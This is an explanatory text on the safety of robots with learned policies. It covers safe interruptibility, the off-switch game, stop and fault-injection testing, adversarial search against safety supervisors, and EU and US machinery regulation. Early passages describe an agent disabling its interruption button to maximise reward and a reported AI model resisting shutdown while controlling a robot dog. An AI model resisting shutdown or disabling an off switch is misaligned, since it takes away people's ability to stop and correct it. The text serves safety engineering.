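Robots often learn with policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which are on-policy and adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes fixes this. In one of its tests, the agent must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. An agent that only maximizes reward should press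 the button, while a safely interruptible one should ignore it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together.

A robot that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to put down a hot pan before a stop it could have expected. Orseau and Armstrong recognise that scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, may need a different solution because the robot should prepare for them.

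A VLA with fixed parameters learns nothing from a stop while it is running, but the next version might. Suppose half of a fleet's runs are outside, people interrupt half of those, and the developer trains the next version only on uninterrupted runs. Outside runs then make up a third of the data. If each new version copies the proportions in its data, that share falls to a fifth after the second update and a ninth after the third. The robots gradually stop going outside, even though no reward is involved. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs can introduce this kind of bias. The developer could correct it by giving the remaining outside runs twice the weight.

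### Giving the robot a reason to accept the switch

Safe interruptibility makes a learner indifferent to being stopped. The off-switch game, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a theoretical model of when a robot would want a person to be able to stop it. The robot is unsure whether its planned action is good for the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

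Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The robot therefore benefits from not disabling the off switch.

This benefit depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if *e* is below 1%. An overconfident robot would therefore expect little benefit from a stop button, even if it shared the person's goals. The model mainly supports designing robots that remain uncertain about what people want, but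 ordinary imitation training doesn't give a policy an explicit estimate of that uncertainty.

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, reported that an AI model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Such results may reflect ambiguous instructions, such as telling a model to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown without specifying which takes priority. Clearer instructions could resolve that conflict, but a person pressing the stop button still needs a circuit that works when the model wrongly prioritises the task.

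## How supervisors and stops are tested and approved

Tests of a stop mechanism shouldn't assume that the policy behaves correctly, because the stop has to work when it doesn't. Testing can reasonably start with the hardware, since the separation distances and switching rules described above all depend on how quickly the robot can stop.

### Measuring the stop

For a stopping test, the robot carries its heaviest permitted load at its highest permitted speed with the arm extended. An engineer triggers the real scanner, and an external camera or laser measures how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels.

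The longest stop doesn't always occur when speed, load and reach are all at their highest, because some controllers slow down an extended or heavily loaded arm. Engineers can test three levels of each, which gives 27 combinations. Ten stops per combination make 270 stops, or 540 if the robot uses two stop categories.

A test of ten stops can miss the slowest reaction times, because the reaction time depends on when the trigger arrives in the supervisor's cycle. If the triggers are randomly timed, the chance that all ten miss the slowest tenth of reaction times is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. It takes 29 stops to bring that chance below 5%. A better method is to trigger the stop just after the sensor has taken a reading, when a camera-based system takes longest to react.

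The result applies only to the robot in its current condition. If worn brakes later lengthen a stop from 0.30 to 0.36 seconds, the separation distance in the earlier example grows by 13 cm, so someone has to repeat the measurement during the robot's life. The result also doesn't apply to loads or speeds above those tested, so the safety system has to limit both.

### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection means causing a failure deliberately and watching the response. The independence tests listed earlier, such as crashing the policy's computer, are examples. The table gives four basic faults, each with a variant that is harder to detect:

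| Fault | Expected response | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wire from the scanner | The robot stops and can't restart before a repair | A short circuit that keeps the signal on |
| Frozen camera | The supervisor notices and stops the robot | The old image keeps arriving on time |
| Late position data | The robot stops or follows its stored safe plan | The delay varies around the permitted limit |
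| Crashed policy | The robot brakes or holds still | The program hangs and repeats its last action |

A frozen camera is an easy fault to overlook. A supervisor that checks only whether images arrive on time will accept the same image indefinitely, even if a person walks into the scene. If the camera adds a counter to each image, the supervisor can detect the fault as long as the counter freezes too. The supervisor can also compare images, since two real ones are almost never identical in every pixel.

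Fault injection can also provide evidence about diagnostic coverage. If engineers inject 29 faults and the supervisor detects all of them, they can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such faults. This assumes the 29 are a random sample of the faults that occur in use, but engineers inject the faults they have thought of, and the supervisor probably has a check for each of those.

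Testing can also miss combinations of faults. A system with 40 possible single faults has 780 possible pairs, and few test programmes will cover them all. The most important pairs start with a fault that nobody notices, because it can still be present when a second fault occurs months later.

These tests also can't detect errors in the specification. For example, injecting component faults into the Cruise taxi would not have revealed why it dragged a pedestrian.

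### Searching for the command that gets through

A supervisor may pass every test with the current policy only because that policy never issues the command that would defeat it. Engineers can therefore replace the policy in simulation with a program that tries to cause an accident. The program looks for

min over c, e of [ min over t of h(x(t)) ]

where c is the sequence of commands, e stands for sensor errors and delays, and h(x(t)) is the clearance at time *t*. If the result is negative, the program has found a way past the supervisor.

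For example, the robot with a switching distance of 1.12 m hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s if the policy keeps accelerating until the brakes act. A policy trained to slow down near walls might never accelerate this way in ordinary tests, but a search would find the collision quickly.

A search can also find an accident in far fewer simulations than random commands. Suppose the possible commands in each period are to brake, hold speed or accelerate fully, and an accident requires full acceleration in ten consecutive periods. Random sequences would produce it on average once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, simulations. A search that changes one command at a time and keeps any change that reduces the clearance needs only about 20, as long as each correct change reduces it. If the clearance falls only once all ten commands are right, the search is no better than guessing.

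If a search in a simulator finds even one failure that also occurs on the real robot, the supervisor needs fixing. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the supervisor is safe, because the search may have stopped too early or the simulator may contain the same errors as the supervisor. For example, if both were designed for a dry floor, the search won't find an accident that happens only on a wet one. The search also can't estimate how often accidents would happen, because it selects situations by how dangerous they are, not by how common they are.

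### What 20 clean runs can show

Most published evidence on safety filters for learned policies consists of small numbers of runs. If none of *n* runs ends in a collision, the highest collision rate *p* that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The earlier bound for failure-free hours also applies to runs. After 20 collision-free runs, the collision rate could be as high as 14%, since 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861. After 30, it could be as high as 9.5%.

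| Runs without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Franka arm results come from groups of 20 runs. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues tested the filter with every combination of three demonstration sets, two tasks and two VLAs, and none of the 240 runs had a collision. Pooling the runs lowers the upper bound on the collision rate to 1.2%, but only for the average over the twelve combinations. One combination could still have a much higher rate than the others.

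The filter also prevented every collision when the researchers doubled the obstacle's width, made it taller, replaced it with an unfamiliar object or moved it somewhere new. But they deliberately left enough room for the robot to get past, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when there is no safe way through.

Römer and colleagues did 30 filtered runs for each of four combinations of policy and task and saw no violations. Successful runs of their sorting task averaged 33 seconds, so 30 of them amount to about a quarter of an hour of operation. On its own, that much operation without a violation rules out only rates above roughly 11 violations per hour.

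Their case for the filter rests on a proof as well as those runs. The proof assumes, among other things, that errors in the measured positions of people and objects stay within a known bound. Testing that assumption directly is much faster than waiting for collisions, since a tracking system can compare thousands of measured positions with the true ones in an afternoon. However, neighbouring measurements tend to share the same error, so a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

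### Missed dangers and false stops

A supervisor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should, and it is easy to reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. To count these mistakes, engineers need to know what would have happened without the intervention. In simulation, they can rerun the same situation with the supervisor off. If the robot then breaks a limit, the intervention was justified. On a real robot, they can use a dummy in place of a person, or have the supervisor only record when it would have stopped the robot. Recording makes it easy to count false stops over thousands of hours, but the robot needs another protection system in the meantime.

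Suppose a supervisor is tested on 1,000 simulated runs, 100 of them dangerous. It misses 2 of the dangerous runs and wrongly stops 45 of the 900 safe ones, so its miss rate is 2% and its false stop rate is 5%. Even a 5% false stop rate is a problem if danger is rare in use. If only one run in 10,000 is dangerous, the same supervisor will make about 500 false stops for every real danger, and staff will reasonably assume that any stop is a false alarm.

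False stops also cost working time. One per hour, with two minutes to check the area and restart, takes

2 / 60 ≈ 3.3%

of the working time, or 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift. In a hall with 50 such robots, restarts would take 100 minutes of staff time every hour, so nearly two people would do nothing else. Somebody will then be tempted to widen a threshold, tape over a sensor or switch the supervisor off, and a supervisor that is off misses every danger. A false stop rate is therefore a safety figure as well as a measure of productivity.

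Emergency stop counts from a robot's log can be misleading, because people also press the emergency stop for convenience, for example to switch a machine off at the end of a shift. The new edition of ISO 10218 calls for a separate "normal stop", which IBF Solutions says should reduce this misuse.

### A robot that never moves

A safety score means little on its own. A robot that never moves scores 100% on safety and makes no false stops, but its safe success rate is zero.

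A collision count alone could have missed the difference between two policies in the hardest scenes of Huang and colleagues' study. One scene had two obstacles in the way during the sponge task, and the other had an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object in the drawer task. With the filter on, the π0.5 policy trained only on direct routes had a safe success rate of 0% in one scene and 5% in the other. Training on more varied routes raised the rate to at least 55% in both.

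The safe success rate should be reported with the safety score, not instead of it. Two robots could have the same safe success rate of 60%, even if one stops short in the remaining runs and the other hits someone. These rates are also uncertain in small tests. For example, 15 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91%.

### After an update

Repeating every test after every update would be ideal, but a developer who retrains the policy each month can't afford it. A more practical rule is to repeat whatever the change has put in doubt:

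| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New policy | Safe success and false stops, and whether the policy's computer can still not change a limit |
| New gripper or heavier load | Stopping time, contact force, and the filter's model of the arm |
| Moved or replaced camera | Position errors, frozen images and delays |
| New supervisor software or limits | Fault injection, the simulation search, and the policy and filter together |
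| New floor or layout | Braking, separation distances and blind spots |

The first row is short only if the supervisor is independent and enforces limits on speed, reach and load. Otherwise, a new policy could lengthen the stop, and the developer would have to start again with the hardware.

### What the EU's new machinery law asks for

In Europe, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets legal safety requirements before selling it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. The regulation covers industrial arms, mobile robots and humanoids, but not cars, aircraft, or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

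The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on the software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to provide those data for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably develop as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way its designers intended.

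Other rules apply to every machine but seem to have been written with learned policies in mind. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its software, and a log of safety software versions for five years. These rules support separate write access and final authority for the supervisor, as described earlier.

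The Regulation does not give a technical definition of "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, says the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning in use, which would exclude most current VLAs because their parameters stay fixed. A broad reading would also include machines whose behaviour came from training, even if they no longer learn. The cautious course for a manufacturer is to assume the broad reading until the Commission or a court settles the matter.

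Authorities can demand a machine's source code if they need it to check compliance, but the Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. A policy's billions of parameters don't fit that definition, and an inspector would learn very little from reading them anyway.

A humanoid that collapses without power seems hard to reconcile with the Regulation, under which a power failure must not create a hazard and no moving part of the machine may fall. The Regulation does leave some room. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, which could include kneeling. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, each manufacturer will have to argue for itself that its humanoid complies.

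### The person who watches autonomous machines

The Regulation introduces a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and warehouse robots. Here the supervisor is a person, not a system as elsewhere in this text. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that the machine sends this person information and alerts, and the person can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection.

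Relying on alerts is more realistic than expecting someone to watch every machine, and it fits another part of the Regulation, which requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs long periods of concentration. But like the robotaxi companies' remote staff, the person receiving the alerts won't be warned of a hazard the machine fails to recognise.

### Third-party assessment and the incentive it creates

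Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Most are traditionally hazardous machines such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers that system, not the whole robot.

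The consequences depend on where the designer puts the learning:

| Design | Treatment under the Regulation |
|---|---|
| A learned policy moves the arm, and a laser scanner stops it | The policy performs no safety function. The scanner is in a category that manufacturers can assess themselves if suitable harmonised standards cover it. |
| A neural network detects people and triggers the stop | If the network counts as self-evolving, an outside body must assess it. |
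| A learned filter keeps the arm away from bottles | The filter performs no safety function if it protects only property, because the law defines risk in terms of injury and health. |

A manufacturer can therefore avoid an expensive and unpredictable assessment by keeping machine learning out of the safety function. This incentive is good on the whole, because it favours the small, fixed, independent supervisor that the earlier arguments support. An outside body would also struggle to assess a network that detects people, because establishing even a 0.1% failure rate takes so many test runs.

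The incentive has two drawbacks. To avoid the assessment, some manufacturers may leave out a camera with a neural network, even though it may detect a hand above a table that a scanner at ankle height can't detect. Others may install a learned filter and describe it as a way to prevent interruptions. Nobody outside the company then has to examine it, although people working next to the robot may come to depend on it.

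The legislators seem to have expected the lists to change. A high-risk category belongs on the list that requires outside assessment if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. The Commission can move a category to the less strict list, so good standards for learned safety functions could eventually weaken the incentive.

The Regulation also places the manufacturer's duties on anyone who makes a "substantial modification". The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A monthly policy update that the manufacturer planned from the start would not qualify. This is convenient for developers, but the original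 risk assessment then has to cover policies that don't exist yet.

### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI has amended the Regulation before it applies. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. In principle, a manufacturer doesn't need a separate assessment under that law.

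In exchange, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery rules. Developers of learned safety functions therefore know which law will apply to them, but not yet all of its requirements. Before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected that manufacturers could use standards written for the AI Act until machinery-specific ones exist.

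### A listing that lasts 135 days

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of EN ISO 10218 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a robot built to them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The decision also listed the 2024 edition of EN ISO 13855.

But the listing is under the old Machinery Directive, and the same decision repeals the entire list from 20 January 2027, when the Directive ends. The presumption therefore lasts 135 days, starting more than a year and a half after the standard was published. IBF Solutions adds that a copyright dispute, which followed a ruling by the EU's highest court, had put the listing in doubt.

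Robots first sold before 20 January under the old rules can stay on the market. Manufacturers of robots first sold after that will need a listing under the new Regulation if they want the presumption. In January 2025, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to prepare the necessary standards (*Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025).

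Without a listing, ISO 10218 would still be useful evidence of good practice, but the manufacturer would have to show how it meets each legal requirement. Taylor Wessing advises such manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. Even if listed, ISO 10218 gives a presumption of conformity only for what it covers. For example, it can support the claim that an arm stops within a certain distance, but not that a neural network recognises people reliably.

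### Guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, addresses that gap more directly. It covers three situations: AI performing a safety function, a conventional safety function protecting people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI helping engineers design a safety function. Most robots with learned policies use the second arrangement.

The report also sorts AI technology into three groups. Engineers can develop the first group under existing functional safety standards. The second group requires additional methods to supplement those standards. Nobody has yet identified suitable methods for the third. A small network with a few numerical inputs might reach the second group. A large VLA would be much harder to place there, which is another reason to keep it outside the safety function.

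TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it as it can with ISO 13849-1. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to build on TR 5469 with requirements, guidance and examples. It could give outside assessors a common basis for judging learned safety functions, but it would not by itself create a legal presumption of conformity in the EU.

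### The position in the United States

The United States does not generally require industrial robots to be assessed before sale, as the EU does. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, but an inspector or a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

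An American factory can install a robot with a learned person detector that no outside body has assessed. This leaves more of the responsibility with the company that uses the robot, which needs to ask the supplier for stopping times, fault test results and false stop rates.
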